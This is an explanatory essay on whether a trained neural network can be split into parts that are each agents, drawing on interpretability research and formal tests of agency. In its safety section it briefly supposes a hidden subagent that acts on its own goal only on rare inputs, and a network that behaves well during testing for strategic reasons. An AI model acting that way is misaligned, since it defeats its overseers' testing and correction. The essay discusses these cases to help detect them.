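# Can a Trained Neural Network Be Factored into Subagents?

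## What counts as a factorization into subagents

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some networks behave as though they had purposes when they win games or work for hours on a piece of software. Researchers in AI safety and the theory of agency have asked whether such a network is one purposeful thing or several, as people sometimes describe a person as a bundle of competing drives. To factor a network into subagents is to divide it into parts that each count as an agent under some stated definition, and to give a rule for how those parts together produce the network's behaviour.

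Whether a trained neural network can be factored into subagents depends heavily on what counts as a part and what counts as an agent. People have used very different standards for both, so even very detailed inspection of the network would leave the question mostly unsettled.

### What a trained network contains

The small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained and took apart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) is a convenient example. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a probability for each of 50,277 possible next tokens. The model computes this output in four stages, called layers, that run one after another. It has a list of 768 numbers at each position in the text, and each layer takes that list as input and adds something to it. The numbers that the model computes afresh for each text are its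 activations. Its weights, or parameters, are the roughly 67 million numbers that determine how one set of activations turns into the next. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

Training measures how badly the model predicts each next token in a text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers normally freeze the weights afterwards, and from then on only the activations vary with the input. Anything that persists in the network across conversations, as a subagent presumably would, therefore needs a basis in the weights.

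A component is any part of a network that someone picks out for study. The units of the architecture are not very good components, though they are the obvious candidates. These units are single neurons, whole layers, and attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In a review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that individual neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to span more than one layer.

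Researchers have therefore tried components that the architecture does not mark out. One is a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Directions can overlap, which may let a network represent more features than it has neurons. Another is a piece of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of their model into 38,912 very simple pieces, of which 9,972 were in use and about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. One can also split the network's output, treating the final probabilities as a combination of several other sets of probabilities. These factors are components only in a loose sense, since they can be found without looking inside the network.

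Most of the evidence about components comes from probes and ablations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. An ablation removes or overwrites a component, often by setting it to zero, to test what the network can no longer do.

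### Four requirements

A subagent is a component that itself meets a stated criterion of agency. A factorization is a set of components plus a rule for combining them that reproduces what the whole network does. Anyone who claims to have factored a network into subagents, and means this as a discovery about the network, takes on four requirements:

1. Separable parts: an experimenter can change or remove one component without scrambling what the others do.
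2. Agency of each part: every component meets the criterion of agency on its own.
3. Recombination into the whole: the components, put together by the rule, give back the network's behaviour.
4. Uniqueness of the division: no rival division does all of this equally well.

Dividing a network into attention heads fails on separability. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 24 heads, six in each of its four layers. The weight pieces with a recognisable function in the attention layers typically spread across several heads, so dividing the model by head would split those functions.

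Separability can also fail less visibly, when two components cancel each other out. Suppose component A raises a word's score by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Ablating both changes nothing, so an experimenter may conclude that neither matters, but ablating A alone lowers the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues count both components as causally important here, and they ask that the output stay the same when someone removes any combination of the unimportant components, not just all of them at once. This stricter test is especially apt for subagents, because two subagents with opposite aims could cancel out in the same way.

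Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition does fairly well on separability, but its parts show no agency. Some parts help the model close brackets, and others help it choose between "his" and "her". Bushnaq and colleagues rightly present these parts as mechanisms, not agents, because a part that helps close a bracket does not weigh one means against another or try a second route when the first is blocked. Saying that it has a goal would add nothing to a description of what it does.

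When the parts of a network are recombined, they may reproduce its behaviour only partly. A popular method called sparse dictionary learning rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very long list, called a dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The dictionary therefore leaves out something that matters a good deal to the model's behaviour, even if each direction in it is meaningful.

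The weight pieces do better, up to a point. The original small model has a prediction error of 2.71 on a standard measure. With all the pieces switched on, the rebuilt model's error is 2.72, a level the original had reached after 82% of its training. With only the pieces that the method rates as relevant to each input, the error is 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12%. This is much weaker evidence for the more interesting claim, that these 205 pieces are what the model is using on a given input. A gap like that would be a problem for a claim about subagents, since there could be an agent in whatever the pieces leave out.

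A network can have more than one factorization even when the subagents in each recombine into it exactly. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probability for outcomes the agent favours more. It combines agents with a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to a weight, and rescales the results to sum to one. Under this rule, a network that gives three words equal probability can be split into two equally weighted members in more than one way.

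| | "red" | "green" | "blue" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pro-red member | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Anti-red member | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Pro-green member | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Anti-green member | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

Multiplying the pro-red and anti-red rows gives 1/10 for every word, which rescales to 1/3 each. The pro-green and anti-green rows give the same result. The network's output is therefore not enough to determine whether it contains two subagents whose preferences about red cancel out, two whose preferences about green cancel out, or no internal conflict at all.

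Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zero probabilities can be split into any number of members from two upwards, all different from one another and from the original distribution. Each member also has no zero probabilities, so it can be split too, and the process never reaches an indivisible member. The theory does not require the members to match a circuit inside the network or a persona (a character that a language model can enact).

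Divisions of the weights face a similar problem. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that a network's parameters can be decomposed in many ways, some more useful than others. It adds three criteria: the components should sum to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any input, and each should be simple. Criteria like these reduce the number of acceptable divisions, but showing that only one remains takes a further argument. Bushnaq and colleagues, who use similar criteria, call components that satisfy all of them strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, though they note in a footnote that this presupposes such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

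### An agent, an agent inside, or nothing but agents

Discussions of agency in networks often conflate the claims that the whole network is an agent, that it contains an agent, and that it consists entirely of agents. Everyday examples show how these claims differ. A conventional chess program is a reasonable candidate for an agent, since it picks moves that lead towards winning, but its table of piece values is not an agent. A moving car contains an agent, the driver, but its metal parts are not agents. A crowd crossing a railway station consists entirely of agents but has no goal as a crowd.

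A network factors into subagents only if it consists entirely of agents. Showing this takes more evidence than showing either of two related claims. One is that the network contains an agent, which requires only one separable component that passes a test of agency. The other is that the whole network is an agent, which a researcher may be able to show from its behavior alone.

How plausible the factorization claim looks also depends on what counts as an agent. *Notes on Compositional Agency* describes the biologist Michael Levin's view that agency is a scale, with no sharp line between agents and other things, and that a system's parts sit slightly lower on it than the system does. On that view it is easy to say that every agent consists of agents, but the statement gets weaker with each level down. If each level loses a tenth of the top score, nothing remains after ten levels, so under any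 fixed threshold the parts stop being agents at some level. The notes also report a much stricter criterion from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, as the notes' author understood it in conversation. On this view, a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes, and a part that closes brackets is far from doing that.

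The word "subagent" has a separate meaning in software products. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its coding tool, defines a subagent as an isolated instance of the Claude model with its own context window, the text available to the model. The main program sends the instance a task and gets back a result. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it. Five of these subagents are then five runs of the same weights under different instructions. Starting or stopping them doesn't change the network, so their use leaves open whether the network itself has parts that are agents.

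### From Minsky to Ngo

The idea that a mind consists of agents is much older than today's networks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces it to the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab, where Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had built a robot that looked at structures made of children's blocks and copied them. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and no single method worked well alone. They concluded that intelligence comes from many specialised processes working together. This went against the view of Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, who had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality".

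In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky sets out to build a mind from little parts, "each mindless by itself", which he calls "agents". Singh explains that such an agent is about the size of a subroutine. Minsky calls a society of these agents an "agency", and notes that an agency looks like a single agent to anyone who considers only its effects from outside.

By this standard, the 9,972 weight pieces of a small language model would count as a society of agents, and factorization into agents would be almost routine. But "agent" would no longer imply that a part has its own goal. Minsky's agents also had clear boundaries because people wrote Move, See and Grasp as separate programs, whereas researchers have to find the boundaries between the parts of a trained network.

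Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wants to find subagents in networks that nobody designed to have separate parts. The plan starts with a mathematical theory that describes intelligent agents through the interactions between their subagents, at every scale from a part of a mind to a country. Researchers would then search networks' weights and activations for the patterns of interaction the theory predicts, work out which behaviour goes with each subagent, and monitor the subagents' activity for signs of lying or other anomalies.

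In Ngo's hypothetical example of the hoped-for result, the highest-level subagents might predict 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and the subagents inside them 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%. Ngo also expects the monitoring to be less than fully reliable, because low-level subagents could combine to produce behaviour that nobody would guess from the high-level ones.

The work is still at the first step. The paper by Lee and colleagues, which Ngo co-authored, is theoretical. So is the project described in MATS's *Richard Ngo*, a mentor profile from a fellowship programme for AI-safety research, in which fellows would help build a theory of coalitional agency, the idea that an agent is a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate. Even with a correct theory, the search could find no subagents if present-day networks are too untidy to have them.

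### Why the answer matters for safety

Suppose training has given a network one badly chosen overall goal, such as winning the user's approval. This goal will affect much of what the network does, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of revealing the problem, and the natural fix is to change what the training rewards. Now suppose the network behaves well overall but has a part with its own goal, which controls the output only in rare circumstances. If those circumstances arise on one input in 10,000, a thousand randomly chosen tests will miss them about nine times out of ten. Retraining on average behaviour might barely change the part. Someone would have to find and ablate it, which works only if the part is separable and really exists in the network, rather than being just one of many equally good ways to describe the output.

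The contrast is not absolute, since a network with a single bad goal might also behave well during testing for strategic reasons. Both cases fit the slogan "You don't get what you train for", which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* to explain why planning inside networks deserves study. They are particularly concerned with mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside them.

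Subagents could also make a system safer. In the essay *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that a subagent on humanity's side might gain influence within an AI because it could easily warn people about the others, even if it never did so. Ngo presents this idea as speculative. It assumes that subagents understand their own situation, which Ngo finds plausible for high-level subagents, such as one corresponding to a broad worldview, but increasingly implausible at lower levels. The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues isolated, which deal with brackets and pronouns, are at a very low level.

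## Tests of agency based on behaviour

A part of a network that helps close brackets is too simple to be an agent, but most parts of a large network are harder to judge and require a test. The most precisely defined tests are based on behaviour, meaning what a system does in various situations and sometimes what it would do if the situation were different. Researchers designed these tests for whole systems, such as a program that plays a game, but one can also apply them to a component by treating its inputs as observations and its outputs as actions.

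### The intentional stance

Most of the tests go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several stances for predicting what an object will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the object's make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. A person playing chess against a computer does much better by assuming that it wants to win than by thinking about its circuits. Dennett holds that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps predict what it does.

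Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A device explanation states directly which output follows which input. An agent explanation states a goal and derives the outputs by working out what would achieve it. Each kind covers many specific explanations, and a weighted average over them gives the overall probability of the observed behaviour. If agents and devices start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

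P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent explanations, and M_device is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. The device explanations were rules that pick the next move from the last move and the kind of cell in front. There are over 100 trillion such rules.

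When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device explanations by a factor of over 100 million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent explanations by a factor of about 900. That factor was even higher, about 100,000, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route there was unlikely to be an accident.

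In the trial that matters most for subagents, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned before reaching it and went to another. If the agent explanations allow only one goal throughout, the triangle's moves favour the device explanations by a factor of about a trillion. If the goal may change along the way, the same moves favour the agent explanations by a factor of about 700 trillion. Orseau and colleagues describe this as an agent that changes its mind. But their calculation is a mixture over sequences of single-goal policies, so the test cannot distinguish one agent whose goal changes from two subagents with fixed goals that take turns controlling the triangle.

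The verdict also depends on how simple each explanation is. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone, because it leaves out why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a strong case for the intentional stance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and this network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a very long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

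However, the simplicity of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. Orseau and colleagues note that in a fully general programming language, a device description can include an interpreter for agent descriptions. The shortest device description is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the length of the interpreter. This limits the odds in favour of agency, and the limit depends on the observer's choice of language. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute makes the problem much smaller.

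### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The agent-versus-device test gives the probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues instead measure how goal-directed the system is in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a particular goal improves predictions of the system's actions, compared with guessing at random. They represent the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

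To avoid assuming that a goal-directed system must be good at reaching its goal, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the policy that achieves exactly that much on average and is otherwise as random as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness, which ensures that the prediction relies on the goal and nothing else. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does:

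MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for the chosen utility function, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The maximum-entropy policies then go towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably the policy pursues the goal. The policy that best predicts this mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 80%, which corresponds to β = ln 2.

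On average, the log of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, while one that moves at random scores 0.

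A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because MEG as defined measures how reliably behaviour depends on the outcome, whether the system seeks the outcome or avoids it. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options. A system that makes ten choices between two actions can score up to 6.9, so the raw score of a small component that makes few choices is not comparable with that of a whole network.

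When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They tested this in a grid where a system has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the goal region grew from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could succeed without really aiming at it. The score for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36. The system kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

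### Agents as systems that would adapt

Both of these tests consider only what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that this is not enough. They describe a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

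Kenton and colleagues also use the example of a mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Changing either p or q can make left the better choice.

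| | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |

By this definition, the mouse is an agent if it knows about the change in q and starts choosing left. If it knows about the change and still chooses right, its earlier success was more like the rock's.

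To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues start with a causal model containing three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. They add a mechanism variable for each, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is p, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is q. An example of changing an ordinary variable is picking up the mouse in one round and putting it on the left. Moving the cheese in every round, so that the mouse has a chance to learn about it, changes a mechanism.

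Their algorithm for discovering agents has three stages:

1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, vary one of the two and check whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them. Repeat this for every pair. For the mouse, this produces arrows from p and q to the decision rule, even though the slip and the cheese come after the decision.
2. Separate goals from means by cutting connections. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position is only a means. Its response to q does not depend on anything further downstream, so the cheese is a goal. The response to q should also disappear when the mouse's choice has no effects at all, which confirms that the mouse was responding for the sake of the consequences.
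3. Label the variables as decisions or goals accordingly, and assign decisions and goals that these arrows connect to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change. They must break ties the same way each time. Only decisions may respond to changes for the sake of consequences. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable, in a way the agents can find out about. Finally, decisions and goals that are linked to each other must belong to a single agent, and every agent must have at least one of each.

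Kenton and colleagues show that the last assumption fails for a human and a robot who both work to satisfy the human's preferences. The algorithm assigns all of their decisions to one agent. It would also treat two subagents with the same goal as one.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts this definition to define "functional agency" for AI systems. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without variables labelled as mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. MEG avoids this problem by giving both versions the same score, but it ignores what the system would do under different conditions.

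### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

The three tests give quite different results for the standard examples.

| | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock that fits a pipe | May wrongly pass | Top score if its size counts as a choice | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Top score | An agent only together with its designers |
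| Frozen game-playing policy | Agent | High score if it plays well | Generally an agent only together with its training |

Suppose the rock could have been any of ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If we treat its size as a decision and the flow of water as the outcome, the rock scores ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which is the maximum. If it could have been only one size, it scores 0. The score depends entirely on which alternatives the person calculating it lists.

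Kenton and colleagues test whether a thermostat is an agent by imagining that the heater cools the room instead of warming it. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room got cold, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. MEG can fail to reflect this distinction. If the heater now always moves the temperature the wrong way, the thermostat's behaviour is as predictable from the temperature goal as before, so it keeps its top score.

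Kenton and colleagues conclude that most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards, are not agents either. The weights stay frozen after training, so the policy would carry on as before if its actions started to have different effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent.

This is a reasonable account of where simple systems get their goals. It is awkward for anyone searching for subagents, because they are searching the network that exists after training. It also doesn't fit the practical reasons for caring about agency, because a frozen policy that plays Go superbly will beat a human opponent whether or not it could adapt to a reversal of the rules.

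### Adaptation within a prompt

The verdict on frozen policies is harder to apply to language models, because their input includes the conversation so far. Suppose a model operates a door with two buttons, and button A opens it. Someone then tells the model that the wires have been swapped, and the model starts pressing B. Its weights haven't changed, but it has responded correctly to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans usually adapt when told of such changes, and they mention natural language as an easy way to tell them.

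Whether the model's policy has changed depends on how we define its policy. The model computes a fixed function f(conversation, situation) that outputs an action. If we treat the conversation as part of what the model observes, the policy is f, which stays the same. If we treat the conversation as how the model learns about its environment, the policy is the rule f gives for choosing an action in each situation after a particular conversation, and this rule changes when the message about the wires arrives.

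The second reading seems better. The mouse also has to find out about a change somehow, and it would be arbitrary to count learning stored in a brain's synapses but not a model's learning from a record of earlier rounds. On this reading, a frozen language model can pass the test during a conversation, for the kinds of change it can pick up. A frozen policy that sees only the current position on a Go board still fails.

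A more demanding experiment would swap the buttons without telling the model and see whether, after a few failed attempts, it works out what has changed. Tests like this also allow for degrees of agency. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes comparing a system's performance with and without an intervention to see how well it has adapted. A system is more robust if it can handle a wider range of environmental changes, and easier to retarget if it can take on a wider range of goals.

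Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can describe any policy as either adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour count. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want a criterion that does not depend on this kind of choice. They divide systems into three classes: those that simply react to their inputs, those that have memory but process information by fixed rules, and those whose own activity changes the rules by which they process information. They hold that only systems in the third class can be agents.

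A language model with frozen weights seems to belong to the second class, with the conversation as its memory, but the same ambiguity applies. The activations it keeps from earlier in the text help determine how it processes the next word, so one could reasonably call them either memory or part of the rules.

### Testing a component

MEG has a serious problem if the utility function is unrestricted, because any component that always gives the same output f(x) for the same input x then gets the top score of ln n. One can define a utility function that equals 1 when the component's output is f(x) and 0 otherwise. The component maximises this function perfectly, so the function predicts its output with certainty.

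A component that helps close brackets and has two possible outputs would therefore score 0.69, the same as the mouse that always reaches the cheese. A broken component that gives the same output for every input would get this score too. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this about policies in general, and say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

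Adding randomness to the component does not help. If the utility of each output is the log of the probability that the component produces it, the best prediction is the component's own behaviour. The score is then ln n minus the component's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is. So with unrestricted utility functions, MEG measures how predictable a component is, not whether it has a goal.

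MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the utility depend only on certain variables, such as states of the environment, and not on the system's own actions. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a related approach using sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. A sparse function cannot reward each of a policy's moves separately, so a policy that does well on it probably has to plan ahead. Xu and Rivera score a policy by how much more likely it is to have come from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from a less goal-directed source, such as picking a policy at random. In small environments with ten states, the best clue to a policy's source was whether it stayed put, which optimised policies did less often.

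Outcomes are harder to distinguish from a component's own output when the component is inside a network. Suppose we score a component by its effects on the activations immediately after it. If each possible output produces different activations, a utility function that rewards particular activations is equivalent to one that rewards particular outputs. We then get the trivial result again, that any component maximises some utility function.

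A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes the problem worse. If a system affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the distant outcome, when one considers all utility functions over each. In a network whose layers run one after another, the complete state after a component has acted is such an intermediate state for everything later. A component will therefore always score at least as high for the next layer's activations as for winning the game. Searching for the highest-scoring goal will tend to find the least interesting one, so anyone testing a component has to choose a distant goal in advance.

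MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to interpretability by using utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. MEG would then draw on more than behaviour. But if the hidden states already encode the network's next action, a flexible enough utility function could again assign high utility to whatever the network does.

Kenton and colleagues' test has a different problem. It counts hardly any component of a frozen network as an agent, but it counts nearly any component that training has shaped as one when combined with its training process. Suppose an experimenter rewires the bracket-closing component so that its output makes a closing bracket less likely. If the network is frozen, the component will do the same as before, because nothing later in a forward pass can affect it. But if the experimenter retrained the network after the rewiring, training would probably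 reverse the component's output. The component and its training process would then together be an agent, for the same reason that a thermostat and its designers are.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would still group the parts of a language model into one agent, as it does with the human and the robot. Training normally adjusts all the parts to reduce a single measure of error, so they share one goal.

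A system needs two goals to contain two agents. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learning design with an actor and a critic. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to choose an action that the critic rates highly. The critic's rule for predicting changes when the environment changes, and the actor's rule for choosing changes when the critic's ratings change, so the algorithm correctly finds two agents.

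This is a very clear case of an agent made of subagents, but it has two limitations. The designers built in the two parts and gave them separate objectives, so nobody had to discover them in a trained network. If one leaves out the variables that concern the critic, the same system also appears as a single agent that seeks reward, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a less detailed but still accurate description. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* starts with a group instead, and counts it as a single agent when its behaviour can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. A group can meet this condition whether or not its members are agents too.

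Language models allow a fairer version of the adaptation test, one that neither excludes nearly every component nor admits nearly every one. The text that a component helps to produce becomes part of the model's later input, so the component could in principle respond to the effects of its own earlier outputs. An experimenter could reverse the component's effect for a few hundred tokens and see whether the component reverses its output to compensate. The bracket-closing component would almost certainly fail, because it would keep producing the same output even though that output now prevented a closing bracket. A component that compensated without any change in the weights would be a much stronger candidate for a subagent.

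### Whether agency depends on the observer

All of these results depend on choices made by the person running the test, and Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

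For subagents, the most important choice is where to draw the agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues cite the example of a learning algorithm that uses a neural network to process its observations. One could draw the boundary around the whole network or around only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers belong to the environment. As for goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees. A utility function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

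Kenton and colleagues had already accepted a version of this. In one of their examples, a blueprint determines what a thermometer is like, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision made to get correct readings. If it omits the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision. If it omits the readings, the blueprint is a decision made to get a certain kind of thermometer. A network with millions of activations allows far more choices about which variables to include.

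Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. That would follow if Abel and colleagues were right, but it does not show that they are wrong. Kagan and colleagues' own classification also seems to leave room for judgement. They list classic on/off thermostats as examples of the first class and "bang bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, as examples of the second. Neither class qualifies as an agent, so the choice does not affect whether a thermostat can be one, but it suggests that the criterion is harder to apply than they hope.

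A property can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving quickly relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, MEG has a definite value once someone has chosen the variables and the utility functions. But physicists have exact rules for converting velocities from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined reference frames for agency mathematically or worked out how to convert between them. Two researchers who divide the same network differently therefore have no general way to tell whether they have found the same subagents, or whether one division is better.

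Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their arguments are weak. For example, they imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random pursues cheese as well as any other behaviour. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0. They object that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But 0 is the right score, because it means that the goal does not help to predict the behaviour.

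Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If these goals lead to the same moves in every situation we test, they will get the same score. The cliff experiment shows this in practice, since a narrower goal than the official one predicted the system's behaviour better. Further experiments can rule out some candidates, for example by offering the mouse something yellow that isn't cheese, but others will always fit.

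Behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this requires an observer who sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and an agent that maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to each new environment. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, and looks for information about goals inside the model instead. There is therefore good reason to doubt that behavioural tests will reveal a system's exact goal, but there could still be a fact about whether the mouse is pursuing something like cheese.

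Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard models treat a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This would be a serious problem for subagents, which would constantly influence one another. But the size of the calculation only makes goal-directedness hard to measure; it does not make it subjective.

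Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because different systems may implement the same goal in completely different ways, and because a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse can be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow".

Rajcic and Søgaard support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but each used a different pair of bell-shaped distributions. They then trained another classifier to predict which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable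 because each goal can be implemented in so many ways.

The experiment does not support such a general conclusion. A network's weights completely determine what it does with any input. If the networks from the two tasks sort some points differently, the difference must be in the weights, and one could find it by running the networks on those points. The classifier's failure to extract it is not very surprising, because many different lists of weights produce the same behaviour. The units in a network with ten interchangeable hidden units, for instance, can be reordered in over 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does, and each order gives a different list of weights. If the networks from the two tasks sort all points the same way, they do not differ in any respect that could count as a goal under a behavioural test.

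It is also doubtful whether these networks have goals. They sort points into groups, and their answers don't affect what they encounter later. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, for example, a frozen network of this kind is clearly not an agent. Failing to find goals in such a network is weak evidence about systems that act in an environment and are affected by the results.

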